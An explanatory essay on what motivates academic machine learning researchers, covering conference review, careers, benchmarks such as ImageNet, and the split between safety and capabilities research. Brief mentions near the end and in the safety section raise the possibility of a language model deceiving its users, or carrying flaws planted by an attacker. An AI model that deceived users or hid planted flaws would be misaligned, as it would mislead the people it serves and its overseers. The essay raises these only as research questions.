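# What motivates academic machine learning researchers, and how it shapes the research they do

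## How academic machine learning works

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Image recognition, machine translation and the language models behind chatbots all use it. Academic machine learning researchers are the doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors who study these methods at universities. They publish alongside researchers at companies such as Google and Nvidia, often as coauthors, and mostly choose their own problems.

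Machine learning researchers publish through a handful of annual conferences. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) take papers on any part of machine learning. CVPR (the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition) specialises in images and video, and ACL (the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics) in language. Reviewers judge each paper in full before the conference, and the conference paper is usually the finished publication, whereas in many sciences a conference talk previews a later journal article.

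### One paper, from idea to citation

A typical project starts when a doctoral student and a supervisor settle on an idea. They then spend some months on experiments and writing. Around the time they submit the paper to a conference, they usually also post it as a preprint, a public version that reviewers have not yet checked, most often on the website arXiv. They can post it without anyone's approval beyond light screening by the site, and it is normally online within days. Other researchers hear of it from colleagues or on social media, and may read it, build on it and cite it months before any conference decides whether to accept it.

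A preprint also puts a public date on an idea. The NeurIPS handbook for authors and reviewers (2026) gives this as one reason for allowing preprints even though reviewing is anonymous on both sides. In 2026 reviewers were generally not supposed to reject a submission because of similar work that had appeared online after 1 March, about two months before the deadline. A group can therefore still publish if rivals post similar work a few weeks before the deadline, but if that work appeared half a year before, the group has to show what its own paper adds.

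Under NeurIPS's 2026 calendar, authors submitted their papers by 6 May, received reviews on 22 July, discussed them with the reviewers from 27 July to 3 August, and learned the decision on 24 September, twenty weeks after the deadline. If a paper is accepted, its authors submit the final version by 6 November and present it in December in Sydney, Atlanta or Paris.

Four levels of people help decide whether a conference accepts a paper. The first level is the reviewers, many of whom have submitted papers to the same conference. ICML requires anyone with four or more submissions to review. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four for each paper submitted. A NeurIPS reviewer rates a paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, then gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). An area chair oversees the reviews for a batch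 of papers, tells the authors which objections they most need to answer, and recommends whether to accept each paper. A senior area chair supervises about ten area chairs and checks that their recommendations are consistent. The program chairs, who run that year's conference, settle the harder cases and make the final decisions.

Reviewers' scores do not alone determine which papers are accepted. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), area chairs argued for some papers over the reviewers' objections and often succeeded, while other papers with high ratings were rejected because an area chair had found a serious flaw. The program chairs also conceded that growth had made the process noisier because they had to recruit less experienced people.

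Anyone choosing a project has reason to consider how reviewers will judge it. To assess significance, NeurIPS asks reviewers whether other people are likely to use the work or build on it, and whether it handles a difficult task better than earlier work did. A paper can count as original without a new method if it offers a new insight into existing ones. Researchers may also label a paper as a high-risk idea with preliminary results, or as a negative result (a finding that something does not work), but NeurIPS expects the bar for both to be high. It also tells area chairs that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't". This is the organisers' impression rather than a measurement, but if they are right, a researcher who picks an unpopular topic has a higher risk of being reviewed unfairly.

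Authors usually revise a rejected paper and submit it elsewhere. A paper that NeurIPS rejected in September 2026 can go to ICML, whose deadline is 22 January 2027 (Huang, Mairal and colleagues, *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*). ICLR's deadline usually falls in the autumn, so there is a major deadline every few months and a group can always be working towards the next.

The last step is citation, which no committee decides. Researchers cite a paper when they use it, argue with it or need it as background, and its citation count grows over years. The total is public on services such as Google Scholar, and people who hire researchers check it.

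### Why conferences matter more than journals

Machine learning researchers favor conferences over journals partly because conferences are faster. A conference announces its decisions on a fixed date, while a traditional journal may put a paper through several rounds of revision over a year or more. By then, other groups may have developed a better method.

Researchers probably publish at conferences mainly for the audience. NeurIPS (2026) has given 88 papers from three journals a place at its December conference (64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*). These papers had already passed journal review, and the organisers describe the benefit of presenting them as "increased visibility". ICML (2026) had 20,456 people on site in Seoul in July and sold out its general registration for the first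 time. People also look for jobs at conferences, and NeurIPS runs a careers site from September to January alongside its company exhibition. Once employers treat conference papers as the mark of a good researcher, researchers have a strong reason to keep sending their best work to conferences.

The conferences accept about a quarter of the papers they receive, and they receive far more than they used to. ICML's submissions doubled in a year, to 24,661. The 2025 figure used for this comparison comes from the organisers' email to authors, which a user quoted in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*. In its fact sheet, ICLR (2026) reported a 68 percent rise over the same period. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reported 24 percent growth at CVPR.

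| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 32% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| NeurIPS 2025 (main track) | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| CVPR 2026 | 16,092 | 4,089 | 25.4% |
| ICML 2026 (main track) | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

These rates understate how often chairs accept the papers they decide on. ICLR's rate counts every valid submission, including 5,042 papers that their authors withdrew, many presumably after reading poor reviews. The chairs accepted 39 percent of the 13,763 papers that went to a decision.

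Acceptance rates have also held up as submissions have grown. ICML accepted 21.5 percent of 5,513 submissions in 2021 and 26.6 percent of 24,661 in 2026. It now accepts more than five times as many papers, so a single one probably does less to set a student apart.

Conference organisers have begun to limit how many papers authors can submit. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) describes growing concern over submissions that "do not necessarily advance the field", and singles out authors who submit many small variations on one theme, which generative AI tools make easier. For its 2027 conference, ICLR set a limit of one paper for newcomers and 20 for other authors, which suggests that some had been submitting more than 20.

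### The career ladder

Doctoral study is the first stage of an academic career and lasts roughly three to six years, depending on the country. Students' prospects depend mainly on their papers at the main conferences, especially first-author papers, and on their supervisor's letter of recommendation. In this field, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and the last is the senior researcher who supervised it. After the doctorate, a postdoctoral researcher, or postdoc, holds a fixed-term research job for a year or more. Postdocs are judged on whether they have a research programme distinct from their supervisor's. Some people in machine learning skip this stage.

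University departments hire new faculty based on their publications, recommendation letters, a research plan and a talk. In the United States, an assistant professor then has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post. The department asks outside experts how much influence the candidate's work has had, and looks at the candidate's grants, students and teaching. These criteria are customs more than written rules, and departments weigh them differently.

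Company laboratories recruit academics at every career stage, often through internships during the doctorate, and they pay more than universities. A publication record helps a candidate get hired, but managers then care more about what the person contributes to the company's models and products. Companies differ in how much of this work they let researchers publish.

Academic and industry research overlap a good deal. NeurIPS requires researchers with accepted papers to disclose funding and financial ties from the past three years, and its examples include sabbaticals at companies, part-time company jobs and donated processors. NitroGen, a candidate for an award at CVPR 2026, describes a system trained on 40,000 hours of gameplay footage to play video games. Its authors came from Nvidia and four universities.

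The career ladder and the conference calendar favour short projects. The three general conferences have about fifteen deadlines between them over a five-year doctorate. A student can fit in several projects of six months to a year and recover if one or two fail. Spending four years on a single question is a much bigger risk, even if the question is a good one.

### Benchmarks and the state of the art

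A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare methods. The state of the art is the best published score on a benchmark at a given time.

The classic example is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people labelled with the objects in them. In the annual contest built on it, each team trained a program on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories and tested it on new ones. The main score was the error rate, the share of images for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network (a program made of many simple connected units, which learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections). Its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Within a few years most computer vision researchers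 had switched to neural networks, much of the older work had dropped out of use, and the best error rate was below 4 percent.

These researchers used ImageNet as a test bed because gains there tended to carry over to other tasks, and few of them cared much about sorting photographs. Several techniques they developed on it later spread to speech and text. Running a benchmark also takes few resources, and reviewers can quickly see from the results whether a method beats its rivals. The drawback is that a new approach usually scores below existing ones at first. NeurIPS reminds its area chairs of this and asks them to encourage risk.

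### Safety research and capabilities research

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems do more tasks, or do them better or more cheaply. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet is one example. Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues the wrong goals.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided safety research into four areas. Robustness research aims to make systems withstand unusual events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring research helps people spot hazards, such as a hidden flaw that an attacker has planted in a model. Alignment research tries to steer systems towards what people intend. Systemic safety research deals with hazards in the setting where people deploy a system.

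Researchers dispute where safety ends and capabilities begin, partly because both are defined by the purpose of the work, and a result can have effects its author didn't intend. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, place calibration under monitoring, which is part of safety. When a well-calibrated model gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains 70 percent of the time. Better calibration improves safety because an operator knows when to overrule the model, but it also makes the model more useful to a forecaster. Likewise, a self-driving car that recognises a tilted or half-hidden stop sign is both safer and more capable. When safety research also improves what AI systems can do, this side effect is usually called a capabilities externality. People who worry about it doubt that a paper belongs under safety merely because its authors had safety in mind.

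Hendrycks and colleagues focused on safety problems that are likely to get worse as capabilities improve, or to get harder for some other reason. One of their examples was that larger language models at the time repeated more misconceptions than smaller ones. This filter is useful, but it depends on a forecast, and a problem that grows with one generation of models may shrink with the next. Their definition of safety is also broad. It includes research "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare but extreme ones, whereas some researchers would reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes. Any count of safety papers therefore depends on the definition used.

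### The question

A new doctoral student in machine learning could try to make training cheaper, prove a theorem about why neural networks work on data they have never seen, build a tool for biologists, or look for ways to detect deceptive answers from a language model. The same basic education would prepare them for any of these. Yet researchers tend to choose similar topics. At CVPR 2026, the areas with the most submissions included image and video generation and the combination of vision with language. Reviewers, deadlines and employers narrow the options but still leave researchers a lot of choice, so these pressures don't fully explain why researchers pick the problems they do.

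## The kinds of motive and how to tell them apart

Machine learning researchers have roughly seven kinds of motive: interest in a puzzle, a liking for novelty, the wish for measurable progress, prestige and citations, competition with rivals, money and resources, and benefit to society. Most people have several at once. The distinctions matter because different motives lead researchers to different problems, and because a new prize or grant may appeal to some motives and not others.

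### Seven motives

A researcher motivated by curiosity wants to understand something puzzling. They might ask, for example, why a very large neural network, which could simply memorise its training examples, still does well on new ones. Researchers with this motive tend to choose questions about things that are hard to explain, whether or not the answer is useful. When the Pew Research Center surveyed scientists, 86 percent said that an interest in intellectually challenging problems was very important in their choice of career. The figure doesn't show how they choose topics, though, and machine learning researchers are seldom motivated by curiosity alone. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), a position paper about research on many-layered neural networks, holds that the vast majority of researchers in that area want their work to have some practical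 use eventually.

Researchers who like novelty want to do something nobody has done before. They tend to move on once a method becomes familiar, whereas a curious researcher can spend ten years on an old problem. This motive favours new tasks and methods over checking old ones. Reviewers reward novelty too, so researchers with no particular taste for it also pursue it. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026), a paper on automatically identifying a text's language, describes this pressure in natural language processing, the branch of machine learning that deals with text. Researchers there typically consider it incremental to show that a well-understood technique still works, and the main conferences treat "Excitement" as a key criterion for acceptance.

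Some researchers like making progress they can measure. Benchmarks suit them because an experiment can show within hours or days whether a change has helped. They tend to avoid problems where nobody agrees on what success would look like. A student with this motive can enjoy raising a score even if it never appears in a paper and nobody else sees it.

Prestige depends on credit, meaning recognition by other researchers, which comes as citations, prizes, invitations and jobs. Wanting credit usually draws researchers to busy topics, because the people already working on them are the ones who will cite the result. It can also draw them to risky work. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, found that risky work in biomedical chemistry was ignored more often but also had a better chance of great impact.

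A competitive researcher wants to beat particular people. This differs from wanting prestige, which a researcher could get by writing a widely cited textbook without beating anyone. First place on a benchmark satisfies both motives. Competitive researchers favour problems with a clear ranking and many entrants, provided they have a chance of winning. One physicist interviewed for *Analysis of the Actual Scientific Inquiries of Physicists I* sometimes abandoned interesting research for fear of not being "one of the strong competitors".

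Money can mean personal income or the means to do research, such as grants, staff and processors. A researcher who wants more income has reason to develop skills that companies pay for, while one who wants research money has reason to work on what funders support. Researchers mostly want research money as a means to something else. A professor applying for a grant may be curious or ambitious, or may need to pay a student next year.

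Researchers who want to benefit society care about what their work does for people outside the field. They have a reason to look for neglected problems, where one more researcher makes more difference. But their choice of problem also depends on what they expect AI to do. The same wish to help may lead someone who expects AI to speed up medicine to work on capabilities, and someone who expects it to cause a catastrophe to work on safety.

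### Earlier classifications

In *What Motivates Academic Scientists to Engage in Research Commercialization*, Lam (2010; journal version 2011) used a shorter list of motives: gold (money), ribbon (reputation and career advancement) and puzzle (the satisfaction of the work itself). She took the three terms from the economists Paula Stephan and Sharon Levin.

Lam studied why academic scientists work with industry, which is a different question from why they choose a topic. She interviewed 36 senior academics, then surveyed scientists at five British research universities in 2007. Of the about 3,100 who received the questionnaire, 734 answered, including 174 in computer science and engineering. Among the roughly 500 who had industry links, 83 percent rated funding and other research resources as important or very important reasons, 59 percent rated intellectual curiosity that way, and 27 percent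 personal income.

Income came last on that list, yet it best distinguished scientists who only collaborated with companies, for example through joint research or consultancy, from those who also patented or licensed inventions or helped to start companies. Of the five groups of motives that Lam compared statistically, income had the strongest link with being in the second, more commercial group, slightly ahead of the wish to apply and exchange knowledge. Curiosity had no clear link. So a motive that few people rate highly can still explain why some of them act differently.

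*Optimists at Heart* (Cook, 2022) applied Lam's terms to researchers who study AI in games. Michael Cook wrote to 114 researchers with papers at two 2021 conferences and received 27 responses, few enough that he advised readers to treat the numbers as anecdotal. On average, respondents rated personal interest 4.7 out of 5 as a motive and commercialisation 1.93, with those under 30 rating commercialisation 1.5. Before showing them any list of motives, Cook had asked for their reasons in their own words, and about half mentioned personal interest.

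Lam and Cook classify the wish to be useful differently. Lam counts the application of knowledge as a puzzle motive, partly because scientists in her interviews saw it as an extension of their research or a duty to the public. Cook counts the wish to see one's work used in practice as a ribbon motive, but concedes that someone might want AI to benefit from their work whether or not it brought them prestige. A researcher who tests medical software because patients depend on it would therefore count as a puzzle-solver in Lam's study and a prestige-seeker in Cook's.

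Nelson (2024), in *The micro-dynamics of scientific choice*, put social benefit in a separate category. He surveyed 409 people who had published in public administration and public policy journals about how they chose projects. He then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding clusters of answers that rise and fall together, and took each cluster as a sign of one underlying motive. The clusters were personal gain, societal importance and intellectual interest. Personal gain seems to combine Lam's categories of gold and ribbon.

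None of the three studied machine learning researchers as a group. Lam's computer scientists shared a category with engineers, and Nelson's respondents worked in another field. Cook came closest, because at one of his two conferences, 12 of the 18 papers on automatically generating game content used machine learning in 2021, compared with none in 2012. But his respondents had chosen to work on games, often after playing them for years, so they may be unusually likely to cite personal interest.

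### Motives, incentives and selection effects

An incentive is an external reward or penalty, such as a job, a grant or an accepted paper. It exists regardless of what a researcher cares about, and people can respond to it for different reasons. Cook says he wrote some papers because they would help him get a job, not because he felt they needed writing. Later, when he had a secure job, he could have ignored prestigious journals, but his students still needed to publish in them. Someone reading his publication list might conclude that he cared about prestige throughout.

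A field can also change without anyone responding to a reward. Suppose 100 research group leaders each chose a topic purely out of interest, and 20 of them chose widely cited topics. Universities hire by citation counts, so each group on a widely cited topic places three former students as leaders of new groups, while each of the others places one. The students keep their supervisors' topics, and the old leaders retire. The next generation has 60 groups on widely cited topics and 80 on others, and the one after that has 180 and 80. The share on widely cited topics has risen from 20 percent to 43 and then 69 percent, although no group leader has switched topics or sought citations.

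This is a selection effect, a pattern that arises because people or practices of one kind stay in the field and others drop out. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) give three conditions for it: research habits must vary, the differences must affect who succeeds, and students or colleagues must pick up the habits of successful researchers. They compare the process to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks grew longer over generations because long-necked animals had more offspring, not because individual giraffes stretched.

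They then simulated a community of laboratories whose members never cheated. Laboratories that published more had their methods copied more often, and their students were more likely to start laboratories of their own. Methods got worse and the proportion of false findings rose. The simulation shows that selection can make research worse without bad intentions, but it doesn't show how much of the poor research in any real field is due to selection.

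Selection can also favour careful work. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) describes a similar simulation in which laboratories could put effort into theory before deciding which hypotheses to test. Depending on the conditions, the community came to consist of either careful laboratories that produced few false results or careless ones that produced many.

Longer publication lists don't prove selection for speed either. If five researchers each write one paper but put all five names on every paper, each can list five papers, though the group has produced only five in total. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, examined more than 200,000 early-career researchers in five areas of science, engineering and health. Recent cohorts appeared on more papers than earlier ones, but output per person was stable or falling once he divided the credit for each paper among its authors.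 The five areas did not include computer science, so the same may not hold for machine learning.

A change in rewards would show the difference between motives, incentives and selection. Suppose conferences stopped accepting papers that report small benchmark gains. Researchers who wrote such papers only to get them accepted would switch to other work within a deadline or two. People who enjoy raising a score would continue for as long as their jobs allowed. If selection explained why such papers were common, established researchers would mostly keep their habits, and the mix of topics would shift over several rounds of hiring.

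### One student, three projects

Suppose a doctoral student has time for one project before the next deadline. She could adjust an existing method to get a small gain on a popular benchmark. She could develop an unusual method that has no clear use yet. Or she could carefully test whether a published safety technique, such as one meant to stop a language model from giving dangerous instructions, fails under conditions its inventors didn't try. The table gives a plausible ranking of the projects under each motive, with 1 as the most attractive.

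| Motive | Benchmark gain | Unusual method | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in the puzzle | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Liking for novelty | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Measurable progress | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Prestige and citations | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Competition with rivals | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Money and resources | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Benefit to society | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A student motivated by curiosity or novelty would put the unusual method first because they know least about how it will turn out. A student motivated by prestige would put it last because other researchers may well ignore it, although the findings of Foster and colleagues suggest that one willing to gamble on a big success could put it first. The safety test would attract attention if a well-known technique failed, but reviewers might see little new in the paper if the technique held up. A competitive student might enjoy using the test to prove another group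 wrong, but it offers no leaderboard to top.

The options are harder to rank by money or social benefit. A benchmark gain is easy to show to an employer, but a grant for safety research could put the safety test first. For social benefit, the student would rank the benchmark gain second only if she thinks more capable systems do more good than harm. If she worries about capabilities, she might rank it last.

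If the student picks the benchmark gain, an observer can't tell whether she wanted progress, prestige, victory or money, since all four would lead to the same choice. If she picks the safety test, she may want to protect the public, but she may also be curious about why the technique breaks, or dislike the group that invented it.

The same difficulty arises with the scientists Lam interviewed. One professor said his group had formed a company because it was "desperate to get funding" to test its ideas. A computer science professor who had founded a company said the point was to make money. Their decisions would look alike in a list of university companies.

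An observer could learn more by watching what happens next. Suppose a rival group posts a higher score a week before the student's deadline. She has lost if she wanted to win, and her paper will probably bring less prestige than she hoped, but if she wanted measurable progress, her method still improves on the one she started from. If she drops the benchmark as soon as someone offers to fund the safety test, money probably mattered, though perhaps only because it let her do what she already preferred.

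The rankings also suggest why few students might choose the safety test even if most respect it. It comes second under six motives but first under only one, and a student with time for a single project will do her first choice.

### Four kinds of evidence

Surveys can ask many people the same question, but respondents typically overstate the motives they consider respectable. Lam noticed this when she compared her questionnaire with her interviews. When she asked about money in the interviews, some scientists joked about mortgages or school fees, and several said money mattered more to their wives. *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) tested a remedy in an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists. Incentives for honest answers increased admissions of dubious research practices, most of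 all for the practices that respondents found hardest to defend. The survey was about conduct, but people may be just as reluctant to admit that they chose a topic for money or to beat a rival.

Low response rates are another source of error. About a quarter of the people Lam and Cook contacted replied, and Lam thought that scientists with active industry links were more likely to answer. A questionnaire can also leave out a motive. Many of the most commercially minded scientists in Lam's interviews talked about excitement and fun, which her list of eight reasons didn't include.

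Interviews can reveal such surprises, and an interviewer can ask what happened first and what the alternatives were. But people tidy up their past, often without meaning to, and remember an accident or a supervisor's suggestion as a plan. Interviewers can reduce this error by asking about particular events. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use rankings of language models, asked participants to describe a specific time when a score had directly influenced a research decision. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) asked natural language processing researchers where their funding came from and how long a project usually took to reach submission, facts that are easier to recall accurately than a motive.

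Interview samples are usually small as well, so they can show that a motive exists but not how common it is. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), a dissertation on why researchers stay in universities or leave them, is based on twelve interviews averaging half an hour. It uses them to show how varied researchers' experiences were and does not try to compare academia and industry across the field.

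Text analysis doesn't rely on memory, because the analyst works from what researchers wrote at the time. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, for instance, read influential machine learning papers for the values they express. The typical error is to assume that the reasons given in a paper are what motivated the researchers. Cook read every AI paper from the 2021 IEEE Conference on Games, and none mentioned the author's personal interest, the motive that his survey respondents rated highest.

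Cook's own first paper shows the gap between stated and actual motives. It was about a program that designs games, and he justified it partly by claiming, without evidence, that such programs could ease the burden on developers. The puzzle drew him to the project, but as a newcomer he thought it safest to give reasons that others in the field already accepted. Text analysis is therefore better evidence of what authors expect reviewers to reward than of what motivates the authors.

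Observed choices, such as the topics people publish on and the jobs they accept, show what researchers did when something was at stake. Economists call the preferences they infer from such choices revealed preferences. A common mistake is to attribute a choice to one motive when several could explain it. For example, Foster and colleagues found that researchers in biomedical chemistry used risky strategies less often than safe ones. Fear for their careers could explain this, but so could interest in established questions, or a selection effect in which people who took risks and failed had left the field.

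Records of choices also omit the options a researcher never had. A student who publishes on small models may prefer them, or may lack the processors to train large ones. Career surveys can help by asking people about both the job they took and their reasons, but the reasons don't always match the job. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Research topic choice*, reviewed studies of what scientists say about their topics and studies of what they work on, and listed the discrepancy between the two as an open question.

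## The view that curiosity and visible progress drive the field

On one view, machine learning researchers mostly choose problems that interest them and let them see their methods improve. They also need citations, grants and salaries, but mainly to keep doing the work. This view fits with how researchers give away their data and code, publish scores that others can check, and often start building on a new idea within days after it appears.

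### What researchers say about the appeal of the work

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three people behind the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, gave curiosity as his reason for doing AI research despite its dangers. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, describes Bostrom talking with Hinton at the end of a conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton, who by then worked for Google, said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The remark reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that scientists go ahead with whatever is "technically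 sweet" and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

Hinton's remark is more credible than most because people usually claim motives that make them look good, and his didn't. But he also thought the danger was far off. He told Bostrom he expected AI "no sooner than 2070", which made it easier to follow his curiosity than if he had expected it within ten years.

Hinton's career is probably better evidence than his remark. He worked on neural networks for decades, including years when most researchers had given up on them, and someone who mainly wanted citations or grants would have had good reason to leave. But reporters interview Hinton because his ideas succeeded, and they don't profile researchers who may have been just as stubborn about ideas that failed. His example shows that curiosity can keep a person on one problem for decades, but not how common such people are.

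He has since become much more worried. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) recounts how he left Google in 2023 and began campaigning to persuade governments, companies and the public of the danger. In The New Yorker's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". Yet at the Royal Society he had already doubted that less intelligent things could control more intelligent ones, so he may have changed his mind mainly about how soon the problem would arise. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying that he has no simple solution to push and that people should think hard about whether one exists. His later worry is consistent with his account of why he did the research.

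Less famous people also say they want interesting work. A Russian university and the technology company VK surveyed 300 machine learning specialists, from junior staff to heads of department, according to the university's news site, ITMO.NEWS. Seventy percent said exciting and unusual tasks were crucial in choosing a workplace, while 48 percent said the same of a high salary. More than half said they turned down routine tasks, such as writing code. The job titles suggest that most respondents worked in companies, and people talking to a possible employer may want to sound adventurous. Still, Cook found a similar ranking among academics studying AI in games, who put personal interest far above commercial success.

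### Shared data, shared code and a public score

If researchers only followed their curiosity, they might end up with thousands of unconnected projects. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, offered an explanation of how their efforts add up. David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford University, credits the field's speed to what he calls frictionless reproducibility, meaning that a researcher can repeat someone else's experiment with almost no effort. It depends on three practices:

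- Researchers share their data, so that anyone can download it.
- They share their code in a form that lets others rerun the whole experiment exactly.
- They take part in challenges, each of which has a public dataset, a task with a numerical measure of success, a set of competitors and a public leaderboard.

Suppose a group in Toronto posts a new method for recognising images, along with its code. A student in Seoul downloads it, reruns the experiment that afternoon and gets the same score. She then changes one part of the method and runs it again. Most changes do nothing, but each failure takes her hours instead of months. When a change does raise the score, she posts her version, and the Toronto group can build on it. The student needs no permission, and she doesn't have to trust the Toronto group, because she has reproduced the result herself.

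Donoho argues that a field needs all three practices, and he gives an example of what happens when each is missing.

| Missing practice | What researchers lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | A common dataset on which to compare methods | Clinical research on private patient records |
| Shared code | The means to build on a winner's method | The Netflix Challenge, a contest with a $1 million prize |
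| Challenges | A defined task that many people try to improve on | Open-ended exploration of a dataset |

In psychology, work can be hard to build on even after researchers share it. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication analysis in which 38 percent of the shared code was unusable and only 31 percent of the analyses could be reproduced. A psychologist curious about a colleague's result may therefore have to reconstruct the analysis before trying out her own idea.

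The leaderboard also affects how the work feels. Donoho draws on Mark Liberman, a language processing expert at the University of Pennsylvania, who has described some of the earliest challenges. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for many of these in the 1980s and 1990s. Leaderboards turned research into a game, and many participants became absorbed in adjusting the model, submitting new answers, seeing the score and trying again. They took pleasure in measurable progress, but there were other motives too. Some winners received further DARPA grants and contracts, and a leaderboard shows a researcher whom she has beaten as well as how much she has improved.

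Donoho goes further and claims that these practices explain the recent progress in AI better than deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) does. He thinks that if some other method had won the ImageNet contest in 2012, researchers would have put their effort into that method and improved it in much the same way. He points out that challenges had already brought large gains in recognising speech, faces and fingerprints in the decades before deep learning.

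That history supports his claim that challenges help, but it doesn't show that they matter more than money or hardware. By his own estimate, the world's computing capacity has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began, and companies have spent billions of dollars on deep learning. Nobody has compared two fields that had equal budgets but where only one shared its data and code. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) records that the journal published 16 responses with his essay, including Lorena Barba's "The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction".

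### Why ImageNet worked

Fast experiments are useful only if a higher score means a better method, and statisticians had good reason to doubt that it would. A benchmark has training data, from which a program learns, and test data, on which researchers score it. If researchers try 1,000 useless changes and keep whichever scores best, they will keep one that happens to suit the test data. Textbooks therefore advise keeping the test data hidden and using it only once. Machine learning researchers ignored this advice, put their test sets online and used them repeatedly.

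In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for his institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, benchmark researcher Moritz Hardt asks why this didn't end badly. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". ImageNet was the benchmark under the most pressure, yet it supported real improvements for nearly a decade.

His explanation starts from the observation that scores don't carry over well from one dataset to another, but rankings often do. When Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by the original procedure, accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percent, but models that did better on the old images also tended to do better on the new ones. Suppose three methods score 70, 75 and 80 percent on the old test and 57, 63 and 69 on the new one. The old score of 80 percent overstates how well the third method does on the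 new test, but that method is still the best of the three.

Rankings also held in a much harder test. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web pictures and made it as different from ImageNet as they could, except in size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that benchmarks are useful for ranking methods, and that the scores mean little outside the dataset.

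Even a tiny dataset could produce a useful ranking of models. CIFAR-10 contains very small pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as frogs, trucks and ships, and more than 15,000 papers have reported results on it. It ranks popular models in largely the same order as ImageNet does. Researchers could therefore try an idea on CIFAR-10, which takes less computation, and move to ImageNet only if the idea looked promising. This must have helped students with little computing power.

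These findings explain how work on a seemingly idle task could advance the whole field. Companies competed fiercely over programs that could tell a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer, though hardly anyone needed such a program. The method that was best at dog breeds was usually best at other images too. On its page *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's research group describes machine learning as a discipline in which "anything goes" and only benchmarks keep the community's work in check. A researcher could follow a hunch that made no sense to anyone else, and colleagues would adopt it if it raised the score.

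Nobody planned this, and theory still only partly explains why rankings are so stable. Hardt thinks researchers avoided problems mostly through luck.

### Interesting work and useful work

A result is interesting if it changes how researchers understand something, and useful if it lets someone do something they couldn't do before. Results are often one without being the other. For example, a hospital may need to know whether an existing program still works on images from its new scanner. The answer could affect thousands of patients, but a researcher would learn little from it. An explanation of why huge networks don't simply memorise their training examples would fascinate researchers even if no engineer ever used it.

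Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who both worked on AI safety, claimed in 2022 that machine learning researchers often care more about whether work is interesting than whether it is useful. They argued that research attracts people who are open to new ideas and look for novelty, so boring topics get neglected even when they matter more in practice. They thought the bias was worst where success is hard to measure. Researchers there can publish work that helps nobody as long as it interests reviewers, and the resulting fads can last for many years.

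The mechanism is plausible. If an idea is supposed to raise a score and doesn't, people will probably drop it within a few conference cycles, whereas an idea with no agreed test can survive for as long as people enjoy discussing it. But Hendrycks and Woodside relied on their own experience of the field. They didn't count fads or compare how long fads lasted in different areas. Doing so would be hard, because where researchers disagree about what success looks like, they will also disagree about whether a topic is a fad or a difficult problem with slow progress.

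If this view is right, curiosity and the wish for visible progress can conflict. A benchmark will keep some researchers making dull but effective adjustments that they would never choose out of curiosity. It may also keep them away from interesting and important questions that have no obvious score, such as whether a language model would deceive its users.

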